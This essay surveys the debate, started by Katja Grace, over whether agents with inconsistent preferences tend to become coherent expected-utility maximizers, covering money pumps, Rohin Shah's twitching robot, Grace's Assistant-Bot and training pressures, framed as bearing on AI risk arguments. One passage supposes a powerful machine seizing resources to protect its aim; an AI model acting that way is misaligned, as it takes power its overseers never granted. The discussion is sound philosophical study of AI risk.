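# Katja Grace on whether incoherent agents drift toward coherence

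## The argument that capable agents become coherent

In 2021 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, asked whether an agent with inconsistent preferences has more reason to become consistent than to become less so. An agent here is anything that makes choices, whether a person, an animal or a machine. The question appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. It bears on a common argument that a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximizes one consistent measure of value, because agents whose preferences conflict lose things they value and gain nothing in return, and capable agents avoid such losses. Some people also infer that such an AI would pursue its goals forcefully enough to be dangerous.

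A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another when both are available. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent is coherent if some utility function can represent its preferences, and incoherent otherwise.

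Suppose an orange is worth two apples to you and a plum is worth half an apple. Somebody offers to flip a coin in exchange for one of your apples. You get an orange on heads and three plums on tails. Counting in apples, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Your apple is worth 1, so the trade is worth making. The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, whose *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) Grace quotes when she sets up her question. Yudkowsky adds that the numbers need not exist anywhere in the agent's head. A hospital administrator who refuses on principle to put a price on a life still behaves as if he had one if he accepts every measure that saves a life for under $500,000 and rejects every more expensive one.

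### The pizza trades

Yudkowsky imagines a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function can represent these preferences, because onion's number would have to be higher than pineapple's, pineapple's higher than mushroom's, and mushroom's higher than onion's, which would make onion's number higher than itself. But this only shows that the preferences don't fit a piece of mathematics, and the person might reasonably not care about that.

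Yudkowsky imagines that the person is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. They prefer pineapple, so they pay a penny to switch. Before the pineapple slice arrives, the seller offers to replace it with onion for free, and they accept because they prefer onion to pineapple. The seller then offers to replace the onion with mushroom, also for free, and they accept again. They are back to the mushroom slice but have one penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it began but with less money.

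Two of Yudkowsky's footnotes answer minor objections. First, someone's taste in pizza might be too weak to be worth a penny, so he suggests imagining a stronger preference, such as not wanting one's house to burn down. Second, someone might ask why it matters that the seller has the penny and the buyer doesn't. Yudkowsky concedes that the example assumes an agent that prefers more money to less. If that seems arbitrary, the penny can stand for the time the agent wasted passing slices around. Nobody else gains that time, and it counts as a loss because the agent could have used it to get other things it wants.

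Yudkowsky says that the buyer has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Here the alternative was to keep the mushroom slice and the penny. A critic can therefore fault the buyer without any view about which pizza is best. A buyer with any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would avoid paying to end up with the original slice.

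The same reasoning applies to rates of exchange. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2, so no single rate fits both.

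The pizza and fruit examples lead to consistent rankings and prices, but not to expected utility, which involves chance. Yudkowsky addresses chance with a slightly adapted version of the Allais paradox, a famous finding about how people choose between gambles. Most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most subjects in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility zero and the two prizes have utilities u(1) and u(5), the first preference requires u(1) > 0.9 × u(5). The second requires 0.45 × u(5) > 0.5 × u(1), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u(5) > u(1), which contradicts the first.

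A person with both preferences is open to a pump of their own. A coin flip will decide whether they get nothing (heads) or play one of the first two gambles (tails), and a switch determines which one. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the flip, the person is in effect choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the bigger prize. The coin lands tails. Now a certain million is within reach, and they pay a second penny to move the switch back. (Had the coin landed heads, the first penny would have bought nothing either.)

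Yudkowsky offers his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proof. He says the actual theorem is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. So he claims only that if humans cannot see a powerful AI defeating its own purposes, it will look to them approximately like a maximizer of expected utility, though it may still have inconsistencies they cannot see.

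### From a loss to a reason

Grace reads coherence arguments as having two steps. The first is that if no utility function can represent an agent's preferences, the agent will do worse in some way than it could have, for instance by losing money for nothing. The second is that the agent therefore has good reason to change, or that we should expect a reasonable creature to change once it notices.

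Yudkowsky's trades support the first step, and Grace's question does not affect it. The second step requires showing that the loss gives this agent a reason to become more coherent, which is difficult because the agent's own standards for what counts as better are incoherent. The buyer lost a penny but welcomed every trade along the way. A reason to change is also neither sufficient nor necessary for changing, since an agent might have an excellent reason but lack the means, and an outside process might make it coherent without giving it any reason.

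### Shah's twitching robot

Grace came to the question through a dispute over what coherence would imply for AI. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs the disputed argument as follows. Whatever you care about, you do best by your own lights if you assign consistent values to outcomes and maximize expected utility. Advanced AI will tend to do what is better by its own lights, so it will roughly maximize expected utility. Maximizing expected utility is pretty much the same as being goal-directed, which means acting across many situations to bring about certain outcomes. With the further premise that a highly competent agent with goals unlike ours is a threat, the conclusion is that advanced AI poses a serious risk.

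In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued against equating expected utility maximization with having goals. He distinguished the claim that intelligence alone lets us infer goal-directedness from the claim that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed machines, and disputed only the first.

His central argument uses a construction that works for any agent. He takes the agent's policy, a full specification of what it would do after every possible history of the world, and defines a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every moment, and any other policy scores less. Every possible agent therefore maximizes some utility function, so we learn nothing about an AI's behaviour from knowing that it maximizes one.

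Shah's best-known illustration is a robot that just twitches. Ronny Fernandez explains why it is harmless in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. The robot simply moves, and the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its movements and 0 to everything else only describes its behavior after the fact. The robot does not want to twitch, and it isn't trying to twitch for as long as possible. A powerful machine with that aim might well seize resources to protect its twitching.

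Shah's construction also explains away the pizza money pump. If the buyer has a utility function over whole histories that assigns 1 to accepting each swap as it comes, then they got exactly the evening they wanted. Grace makes the same point with a trip to Paris. A traveller who pays to fly there and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted to be in Paris for a bit. The theory of rational choice does not settle how finely an agent may divide up the things it wants.

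Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed a connection between goal-directedness and utility maximization. The after-the-fact utility function doesn't help predict the robot, since a short program that prints "twitch" over and over does just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and works out which movement scores 1. But the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to ask what would help it win. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximizer of expected utility is the most efficient way to predict it. Shah replied that this definition is too broad to support an argument for AI risk. Many people can best predict their laptop by assuming it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not worry about it taking over the world. He also saw no conflict with his own post, which had urged people to base their worries on goal-directedness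 rather than utility maximization. That seems right to me, since Fernandez offers a test for which systems have goals but no reason to expect that intelligent systems will pass it.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Fernandez offers a test for which systems have goals, and no reason to expect that intelligent systems will pass it."]

### Grace's reply

Grace's answer, published in March 2021, has two parts. The first is that Shah's argument is about logical implication, but probability is what matters. He shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but it could still make some kinds of behaviour far more likely than others.

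Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its actions does not show that it is coherent. Suppose the twitching creature twitches because it has conflicting urges. If it can notice and correct the conflict, Grace expects it to do so, which will change its behaviour, even though an observer could have found a utility function that fit the twitching.

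Her more realistic case is Assistant-Bot, a software assistant dealing with a gym on its owner's behalf. It offers to buy a membership at $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Next, it accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, $1 more than the original price, and can't attend the morning classes.

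An observer could excuse this too, by supposing that Assistant-Bot likes that exact sequence of actions or enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot. But Grace stipulates that it just prefers its owner to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and that it weighs these with different strengths in different comparisons. Its policy then gives away money for nothing, although it prefers money to nothing, and Grace takes this preference as a reason for it to change the policy. She also mentions pressure from an agent's makers and from competition, but concentrates on how the agent would reform itself.

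Grace describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show that internal conflict can be real even when behaviour does not reveal it. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once the couple agrees on where to go.

Grace guesses that reform would make an agent more goal-directed, because a reformed agent will usually resemble its former self with less conflict. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins. With a settled rate it wastes less, and so pushes the world more effectively in one direction. She offers these as plausible hypotheses and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is.

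### The exchange in the comments

In a comment on the LessWrong version of Grace's post, Shah replied that she had mistaken his target. He thought the argument for maximizing expected utility worked if one assumes that an agent cares about fairly simple things. He objected to people who leave out that assumption and reason from "this agent is superintelligent" to "it must care about something" using the principles of rationality. He found it at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

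Grace then distinguished between weakly and strongly having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, so that its decisions maximize expected utility. She had been defending the argument from weak goals to strong ones, while Shah had been denying that intelligence guarantees even weak ones. Shah replied that this was basically right and that the argument from weak to strong made sense, but like Grace he did not know how large the effect would be. She pictured no effect in agents without goals. In all other agents, she thought the effect might be substantial, or might be faint until an agent is close to fully goal-directed.

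The word "imply" in Shah's title caused part of the trouble. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, pointed out that in ordinary speech it suggests likelihood, whereas Shah meant strict logical consequence. Bensinger proposed "entail", which is now in the title.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was not satisfied by the agreement. He thought the argument still lacked an account of what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility, which a better probabilistic argument does not supply. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she defines a preference in a footnote by whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That definition is behavioural, so Shah's construction applies to it. Ngo therefore objected that the claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become maximizers was unclear, not that it was false. He said he didn't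 know what it meant, and thought nobody else did either.

Ngo compared utility to the health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they clearly relate to health, but that doesn't mean humans have any. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that such points would be a great advance if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first, even if "damage" were left undefined. Ngo agreed about deciding whom to treat, but he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing health points, because the concept has no clear meaning at the level of cells and tissues. He thought people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make a similar mistake.

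Ngo's objection seriously weakens the Assistant-Bot example, which works because Grace tells us what the bot wants. Grace herself says that a creature that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent if what it values is Tuesday-red balls. Another creature might make the same trades without caring about the day, and be inconsistent. We can't tell the two apart from their trades alone, because we also need to know which differences matter to each creature.

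### The premise Grace set aside

Even with the preferences known, the case for reform needs the second step of the coherence argument, which Grace was unsure about. In footnote 4 of the AI Impacts version, attached to her statement that the twitching creature will correct its preferences, she writes that it is not clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should "necessarily want to reform, by its own lights". She calls this "a question for another time", assumes for the post that coherence arguments do have that implication, and guesses that in practice such creatures often do want to reform.

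Another footnote to the AI Impacts post suggests where the doubt comes from. It seems to Grace that an agent with any incoherence can logically value any bundle of things at any price. The doubt reappears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote in April after the exchange and that Shah approved. There she lists conditions that must hold before the risk of loss changes an agent. One is that the risk motivates the agent to become coherent. The agent might instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that it considered good individually. Grace later took up that possibility in a question on LessWrong, testing a premise she had assumed in her reply to Shah.

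## How one inconsistency could make everything equally good

Grace posted her question on LessWrong later in 2021, warning that she had not read most of the coherence arguments and might be misunderstanding them. She objected that losing a penny for nothing is bad if you have a coherent utility function but not obviously bad to the pizza buyer, so the loss may not give the buyer a reason to become coherent.

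Over the whole evening, the buyer paid a penny to end up with the slice they started with, but each of the three trades got them a slice they preferred to the one before. Grace asks why the buyer should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements, when both descriptions of the trades are true.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed these matters with Grace, makes the related point that a buyer who escapes a money pump by refusing to trade still gives something up. People who use money pump arguments often present stopping as harmless. But a buyer who keeps the mushroom slice turns down pineapple, which they prefer. If they stop at pineapple they miss onion, and if they stop at onion they miss mushroom. Wherever they stop, they go against a preference they really have, and they may care about that preference more than about a penny.

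Still, the buyer also prefers more money to less, so the loss is bad by one of their own standards. Grace goes a little too far in suggesting that it looks bad only to someone who is already coherent. To raise her question, she only has to claim that the buyer's preference for more money has no priority over their other preferences.

### Apples at two prices

Grace then argues that even a tiny inconsistency can spread to everything an agent values. Suppose an agent considers an apple as good as $1. Four apples are then as good as three apples and $1, two apples and $2, or $4. On a graph of apples against dollars, these bundles lie on a straight line. Economists call a line joining all the bundles an agent values equally an indifference curve. A rational agent's curves need not be straight, but straight ones keep the example simple. Bundles on lines further from the origin are better. Trading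 apples for $1 each moves the agent along its line, never onto a better or worse one.

If the same agent also considers an apple and $2 equally good, this adds a second set of lines that cross the first. Four apples now lie on one line with $4 and on another with $8. The agent can sell its four apples at $1 each, then spend the $4 on two apples at $2 each. It is indifferent to each trade, so by its own valuations four apples are worth the same as two.

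The agent can also trade in the other direction, selling two apples for $4 and using the money to buy four at $1 each. It gains a dollar each time it buys an apple at $1 and sells it at $2, and loses a dollar each time it does the reverse. With enough rounds, it can reach any sum. Grace notes that this makes four apples equal to a debt of $1 and also to winning the lottery.

A little algebra shows why no bundle is out of reach. Let s be the number of apples the agent sells at $1 and t the number it sells at $2, with negative numbers for purchases. To change its holdings by A apples and M dollars, it needs

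s + t = −A and s + 2t = M.

The solution, t = A + M and s = −2A − M, exists for any A and M. For instance, going from four apples to a debt of $1 means A = −4 and M = −1, so the agent sells nine apples at $1 and buys five at $2. If both prices were $1, the equations would have a solution only when M = −A, so the agent would stay on its original line.

Inconsistency in the price of one good spreads to others. Suppose the agent consistently values a loaf of bread at $2. When it values an apple at $1, the loaf is worth two apples, and when it values an apple at $2, the loaf is worth one. The loaf now has two prices in apples. The same goes for anything else the agent would exchange for apples or dollars, so one inconsistent price among any number of consistent ones seems to leave the agent implicitly indifferent between everything.

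Grace compares this with logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose you believe both that it is raining and that it is not. From "it is raining" you can infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". Since you also believe it is not raining, you can conclude that the moon is made of cheese. In the same way, she suggests, an agent with one inconsistent valuation can derive any other valuation.

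The inconsistency also affects how the agent values changes to itself. Suppose it could take a pill that fixes its apple price at $1.50, or one that widens its two prices to $1 and $3. The first would save it the dollar it can now lose on each round, while the second would let it lose two. But by its own valuations, any amount of money is worth the same as any other, even a debt, so it can argue for either pill. Grace grants that such an agent can call it better to become more coherent, but it can equally call it better to become less coherent. She asks whether coherence wins out for some reason. She would like a version of the coherence arguments that works for people who want to apply them to alien AI minds, even if it only gives the practical considerations that push people one way.

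### Does the agent have to draw the conclusion?

The argument relies on the rule that if X is as good as Y, and Y is as good as Z, then X is as good as Z. A coherent agent follows this rule because its utilities are numbers, and the rule holds for numbers. But the apple agent is incoherent, and nothing in the story establishes that it follows the rule.

Grace herself had supplied the material for this objection in March. In a footnote to her reply to Shah, she doubts whether "preferences" is the right word for what an incoherent creature has, and leans toward "decision criteria". A creature might choose X over Y and Y over Z, but those choices need not settle what it does when offered Z and X. Another footnote lists some forms such criteria could take: comparisons between pairs of things, a table that matches situations to actions, or noisy feelings about the options combined with rules about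 which feelings to act on. An agent that works from a table does what the table lists, without needing to work out what the entries jointly imply.

An agent could be indifferent between an apple and $1, indifferent between an apple and $2, and still take four apples over two whenever it is offered both. If a preference is a disposition to choose, this agent prefers four apples. An observer has derived the supposed equality between four apples and two.

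Grace says that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, just as people with slightly inconsistent beliefs don't think they believe everything. In *Coherence and Knowability*, Rosa discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Someone with many beliefs may sensibly also believe that at least one of them is false, since nobody gets everything right. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the person does not infer whatever they please from them.

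An agent that ignores the implications can still lose by trading. Suppose a trader pays $1.01 for an apple and charges $1.99, each a cent better than the agent's own valuations of $1 and $2. If the agent uses its lower valuation when selling and its higher one when buying, it welcomes every trade. It sells four apples for $4.04, buys two for $3.98, and ends up with two apples and six cents. But it prefers four apples to two when it compares them directly, and it can see that six cents does not make up the difference, so by that standard the trades as a whole went badly.

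This limits Grace's argument. An agent that accepts everything its valuations imply has no fixed standard by which losing apples is bad. But if an agent doesn't accept all of those implications, it still prefers more apples to fewer, so it has a reason to stop losing them. Its reasons for making each trade may outweigh that one, but it has no obvious reason to prefer more waste.

### Circles of pizza and crossing prices

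The pizza buyer and the apple agent are incoherent in different ways. The buyer has a definite choice for every pair of toppings, and a person can make all of those choices even though they form a circle. Carlsmith contrasts circles like this with direct contradictions, such as deciding both to buy a suit and not to buy it, which nobody can carry out.

The apple agent is closer to the contradiction. If someone offers it $1.50 for an apple, it should sell according to its $1 valuation and keep the apple according to its $2 valuation. It can't do both, so something else, perhaps its mood or the wording of the offer, determines which it does. If it uses the $1 valuation when selling and the $2 valuation when buying, it loses money on every round. If it uses them the other way round, it buys apples for $1, sells them for $2 and gets richer. So having both valuations doesn't by itself mean that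 the agent will lose money.

The two cases also differ in what follows if the agent does accept the implications. A chain of indifferences leads to the conclusion that everything is equally good. This is coherent, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number represents it. The agent could therefore become coherent in one step by ceasing to care about anything. In March Grace thought that reform would rarely end this way. The pizza buyer can't become coherent by accepting the implications of the circle, because they make mushroom pizza better than itself.

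The apple agent has the same trouble, because Grace's graph assumes that more money is better. The agent prefers $2 to $1 but considers each equal to an apple, so an apple is better than an apple. Calling the agent "indifferent between everything" therefore understates the problem, because it can derive that any bundle is equal to any other and also that it is better or worse. This makes the comparison with logic closer. Grace's conclusion still holds, since an agent that accepted all this could still argue for reform in either direction.

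An inconsistency in pizza preferences also spreads less easily. While the swaps are free, the buyer only cycles through three toppings and risks nothing else they own. Their money is at risk when they are willing to pay for a swap. The inconsistency in apple prices spreads at once because prices apply to any number of apples and connect them to everything else that money can buy.

### Keeping the damage in one place

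Grace was unsure that every incoherent creature values everything equally. She thought a creature might have only a restricted region of incoherence, but said she had not thought this through.

An inconsistency can affect only some of an agent's choices, even with just apples and dollars. For example, an agent might always value an apple at $2 when its total holdings are worth $10 or more at that price. Below $10, it sometimes values an apple at $1 instead, but only for trades that keep it below $10. All holdings below $10 then become equally good to the agent. Above $10, its indifference curves never cross, so it can still distinguish $100 from $200, and no series of acceptable trades will take it from one to the other. The agent is therefore vulnerable only when its holdings are worth less than $10.

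A commenter on Grace's question suggested a different barrier, between sacred and secular values. A person might have inconsistent preferences among ordinary goods and still rank the things they hold sacred consistently, provided they refuse to trade between the two. The commenter added that trade in one direction is also safe. For example, a parent might spend any amount of money on a child's safety but accept no amount to reduce it. The parent's inconsistent preferences about apples then can't lead, through a series of swaps, to the child being less safe.

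This works only where people can actually refuse the trade. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator refuses to put a price on life, but he has a budget, and each time he turns down an expensive treatment he trades some chance of saving a life for money. If his spending decisions conflict, the inconsistency extends to the value of life, which he meant to protect. So this kind of barrier depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its values, and a limited budget makes it hard to maintain.

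### What counts as more coherent

The definition of coherence used so far doesn't allow for degrees, but Grace asks about agents becoming more or less coherent. Answering her question requires a way to measure how far an agent is from being coherent.

One obvious measure of incoherence is the money at risk. Suppose the apple agent narrows its prices from $1 and $2 to $1.40 and $1.50. If it buys at the higher price and sells at the lower one, it now loses 10 cents a round instead of $1. By this measure it has removed nine tenths of its incoherence, and an agent that dislikes losing money has a reason to take each small step that narrows the gap.

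Narrowing the gap between the agent's two prices doesn't change what its valuations imply. The two sets of lines still cross, though at a narrower angle, and as long as they cross, the agent can reach every bundle. It just needs more trades. To lose a dollar, it now buys and sells ten apples instead of one, and to reach a million dollars, it needs ten million rounds instead of one million. Its valuations imply total indifference between bundles until the two prices are exactly equal, at which point that indifference disappears all at once.

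An agent that took the implications seriously would therefore gain nothing by reducing its inconsistency a little at a time. For an agent that mainly cares about what it stands to lose, small reductions are worthwhile, but it has less reason to continue as the inconsistency shrinks. Once the possible loss is 10 cents a round, removing it may not be the best use of the agent's time.

The measures can also differ on which agent is more coherent. One agent might have a single large conflict about apples, while another has twenty tiny conflicts about twenty different goods. Which is worse depends on the trades the agents will actually encounter. *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025), an article in the *Philosophical Review*, argues that avoiding incoherence isn't enough to make attitudes coherent. Random, unrelated attitudes may not conflict, but they don't support one another either. On this view,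 an agent that resolves its conflicts by giving up most of what it wants becomes less incoherent but not much more coherent.

### Reasons to be coherent as such

Philosophers were already debating a similar question, which Niko Kolodny put in the title of his paper "Why Be Rational?" (2005). Jonathan Way's survey *The Normativity of Rationality* reviews two answers: that coherence helps you do other things you should do, and that you can't be an agent without it. Neither holds in every case. Someone who wants a job and believes that getting it requires killing a rival can become coherent by intending the murder. There are also incoherent agents, so agency doesn't require coherence.

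Daoust (2020) reports that John Broome is convinced we ought to be coherent but can't find a satisfactory argument for it. *Vindicating the normativity of rationality* replies that demanding an independent justification is a mistake, like demanding a selfish reason to be moral. Way finds this only partly convincing. A promise to send a friend a postcard is a reason to send one, but the reasons for coherence are much less clear.

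In Rosa's summary, Kolodny's own explanation treats incoherence as a sign of error. No body of evidence supports both a statement and its denial, so a person who believes both has misjudged the evidence somewhere and has good reason to re-examine their beliefs. The explanation is harder to apply to a taste for pizza, because there may be no evidence for the buyer to misjudge.

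## What could move an agent toward coherence, and where it would stop

Most of the answers Grace received on LessWrong described things that make people and other creatures more consistent in practice. These meet her objection only if they are more likely to close the gap between an agent's two apple prices than to widen it.

### What the agent can notice

The longest answer came from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on the brain's algorithms. He starts from preferences about future states of the world. He prefers a future where he feels great and everyone loves him to one where he is in agony and everyone hates him, even if many other futures are hard to rank. Someone who enjoys making a waiter swap pizzas loses nothing by returning to the same pizza, so Byrnes thinks coherence only makes sense for preferences about how things turn out.

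Nobody can hold a whole future in mind, so people attend to some aspects of an option and ignore others. Byrnes thinks this naturally produces circular preferences. Suppose you can choose between a lovely set of five plates, a mixed set of five lovely plates and ten ugly ones, and a plain set of five OK plates. You choose the mixed set over the lovely set because it has more plates, and you can keep the ugly ones as spares. You choose the plain set over the mixed set because its average quality is higher, and the lovely set over the plain set for the same reason.

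Byrnes says he knows of nobody who has run this exact experiment. When he reused the example in a later essay, a reader objected that the mixed set contains five plates better than anything in the plain set, so nobody should choose the plain one. Byrnes suggested imagining a jumble of fifteen plates of the same design, ten of them cracked or chipped. Many people would reject the whole lot without thinking of picking out the good five.

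Suppose each swap costs 25 cents. You start with the lovely set, pay for the mixed one, pay for the plain one, and pay again to get the lovely one back. You end up with the same plates and 75 cents less. Byrnes expects people to notice the problem quickly, because they also compare "three steps ago versus now" and see that they are worse off in every respect.

Grace could reply that this is only one of four comparisons, and that the other three favoured the swaps. Byrnes answers that people learn a habit of noticing when two of their preferences conflict, and of preventing it. The habit lets them satisfy more of their preferences at once, so it tends to benefit them and they keep it, whereas a habit of creating conflicts would not benefit them in the same way. He compares this to a market, which becomes more consistent as traders look for price differences to exploit.

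This gives the change a direction only if whatever strengthens the habit responds to the final result. If each swap gave you a small thrill and the missing 75 cents never bothered you, you would learn to keep swapping. Byrnes is describing creatures that learn from losses, as people mostly do. He expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too, and to correct them as they learn, though any that remain might just become harder to notice.

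Looking ahead does not reliably protect an agent that keeps its incoherent preferences. An earlier money pump already worked on an agent who foresees every offer and reasons backward from the last choice to the first. Its weakness is that it assumes the agent would still trust its own future rationality at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid that assumption with a series of offers in which backward reasoning always recommends a move that ends the series.

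In April 2021, AI Impacts listed four conditions that must hold for a risk of loss to make an agent more coherent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in a logical relationship among all the agent's preferences. The likely loss must be large enough for the agent to make fixing the inconsistency a priority. The risk must motivate the agent to become coherent. And the agent must be able to alter its own preferences.

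An agent that can inspect and alter its preferences could make them less coherent, so only the condition about motivation, which is the one in dispute, concerns the direction of change. Byrnes explains how people come to meet that condition, which is roughly the practical account Grace asked for, but he does not show that every incoherent agent must meet it.

Other comments in the thread bear on how much loss an agent will tolerate. One commenter was happiest when not feeling like an agent, and thought coherence was burdensome and mainly useful in adverse situations, such as a threat to survival. Another pointed out that noise in the brain makes people choose at random between options they value almost equally. These choices look inconsistent, but people lose little by them. In rock paper scissors, choosing at random is even the best strategy, because an opponent can exploit any favourite.

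### Makers, training and competition

In her March post, Grace named two other routes to coherence besides an agent reforming itself. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, might favour coherence. Coherent agents might also have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. She expected these routes to work much like self-reform but had not thought them through.

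They differ from self-reform in that the incoherent agent no longer sets the standard for what counts as a loss. If your machine sells four of your apples and comes back with two, you have a reason to fix it even if the result is arguably fine by the machine's own standards. Byrnes makes a similar point about designers, who presumably won't want an AI that concludes that all futures are equally good.

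But a maker has reason to bring an AI's preferences into line with their own, which is not quite the same as making the AI coherent. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys one on Tuesday for $15 because it values red balls more on that day. Grace notes that you and the AI together could have done better, so you have a reason to change it. You have this reason even though the AI was already coherent. And a maker with circular preferences might be satisfied with an AI that shares them.

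Competition could favor coherence whether or not any agent wants to be coherent. One commenter answered Grace by distinguishing creatures from systems in general. A rock has no tendency to turn itself into something with a goal, but creatures come from evolution, and those that go back and forth endlessly tend to die out, either because other creatures evolve to exploit them or because they waste energy. In an example from another LessWrong discussion, an animal with circular preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots might get stuck walking between them in a single room, wasting energy even with nothing exploiting it.

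Competition pushes creatures toward coherence most strongly where inconsistency wastes resources they need to survive. Grace observes that this pressure has not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. There may also have been pressure the other way, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. She adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution a very long time, so the slow pace of change in humans is a poor guide to machines.

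Developers usually train a machine learning model in isolation, repeatedly adjusting it to perform better. *Agency and Coherence* argues that this puts less pressure on the model to become coherent than competing against scheming, coherent agents would, but that even gentle pressure adds up over enough training.

In a more recent exchange under Shah's post, one commenter argued that almost any reinforcement learning setup, in which a system learns from scores, will remove circular behaviour if the scores depend on later outcomes, because strategies that go in circles score worse. An AI could in theory have a utility function that favours a history full of circular trades, as Shah's construction allows, but the commenter expected training to eliminate such preferences. Someone replied that this argument adds a premise Shah had said was missing, that the agent cares about outcomes. The replier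 thought training on outcomes was a good reason to accept the premise, and expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no airtight theorem showing that they would.

Such training does favour coherence, because the grader has in effect decided whether to judge the pizza buyer's evening by the lost penny or by the swaps. A grader who scores only the final result counts the lost penny. A grader who gave a point for every swap the buyer welcomed would train the buyer to keep swapping in a circle. Training also can't correct a circle that never comes up or never affects the score.

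### Losses at either price

An agent may have a reason of its own to avoid waste even while its valuations conflict. Grace's apple agent accepts trades that turn four apples into two only because it sells at its $1 valuation and then buys at its $2 one. Under either valuation alone, the agent ends up worse off, going from $4 worth of apples to $2 worth if an apple is worth $1, or from $8 worth to $4 worth if an apple is worth $2. It can therefore object to the trades without first deciding what an apple is worth.

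The same test distinguishes between Grace's two directions of reform. Widening its prices to $1 and $3 would cost the agent an extra dollar on each losing round. That is bad whatever an apple is worth, so the agent has a reason against widening the gap and no matching reason for it.

This reply assumes that the agent keeps its two valuations apart and judges the whole series by each in turn. An agent could instead chain them together, as in Grace's argument, and accept every conclusion. It could then still argue that the loss doesn't matter, and the example doesn't rule out such an agent. The reply also assumes that more apples and more money are better on both valuations.

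It doesn't apply directly to the pizza buyer, who has three pairwise choices among toppings and no complete valuation to consult, but it does apply to the plates. Byrnes traces the circle in the plate preferences to two underlying preferences, one for prettier plates and one for more plates, each of which gives a consistent ranking. The circle appears because different comparisons bring different preferences to mind. Neither preference gives you a reason to want the same plates and 75 cents less.

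The test doesn't settle many trades. For example, buying an apple for $1.50 is a bad deal if apples are worth $1 and a good deal if they are worth $2. The agent could accept only trades that lose on neither valuation. It would then sell apples for $2 or more and buy them for $1 or less. The plate owner, following the same rule, would swap the plain set for the lovely one and refuse every other swap. Neither would trade in circles, but the apple agent would still have no single price for an apple.

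### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had already made a general case for agents like this in his post "Why Subagents?". His example is a committee of two that chooses a pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the other's topping is included. Both accept a change from plain cheese to either topping. But once they have one topping, the member who wants it blocks a switch to the other.

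Nobody can money-pump this committee. Every change it accepts leaves at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of changes can bring everyone back to the start with less money. Yet its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor values the two equally. If it valued them equally, it would switch in either direction for free, but it keeps whichever one it has.

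No utility function can represent the apple agent once it follows the veto rule. It prefers $1.60 to $1.40, but it won't trade an apple for either amount, or either amount for an apple. If refusing to trade meant the options had equal utility, $1.40 and $1.60 would each have the same utility as an apple, and so as each other.

Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no circles. This includes the preferences of a person who notices a circle and stops, because the person's memory has changed and so they have not returned to the starting point, even though they have the same plates as before. The plate owner with Byrnes's habit may therefore stop losing money without ever acquiring a single utility function.

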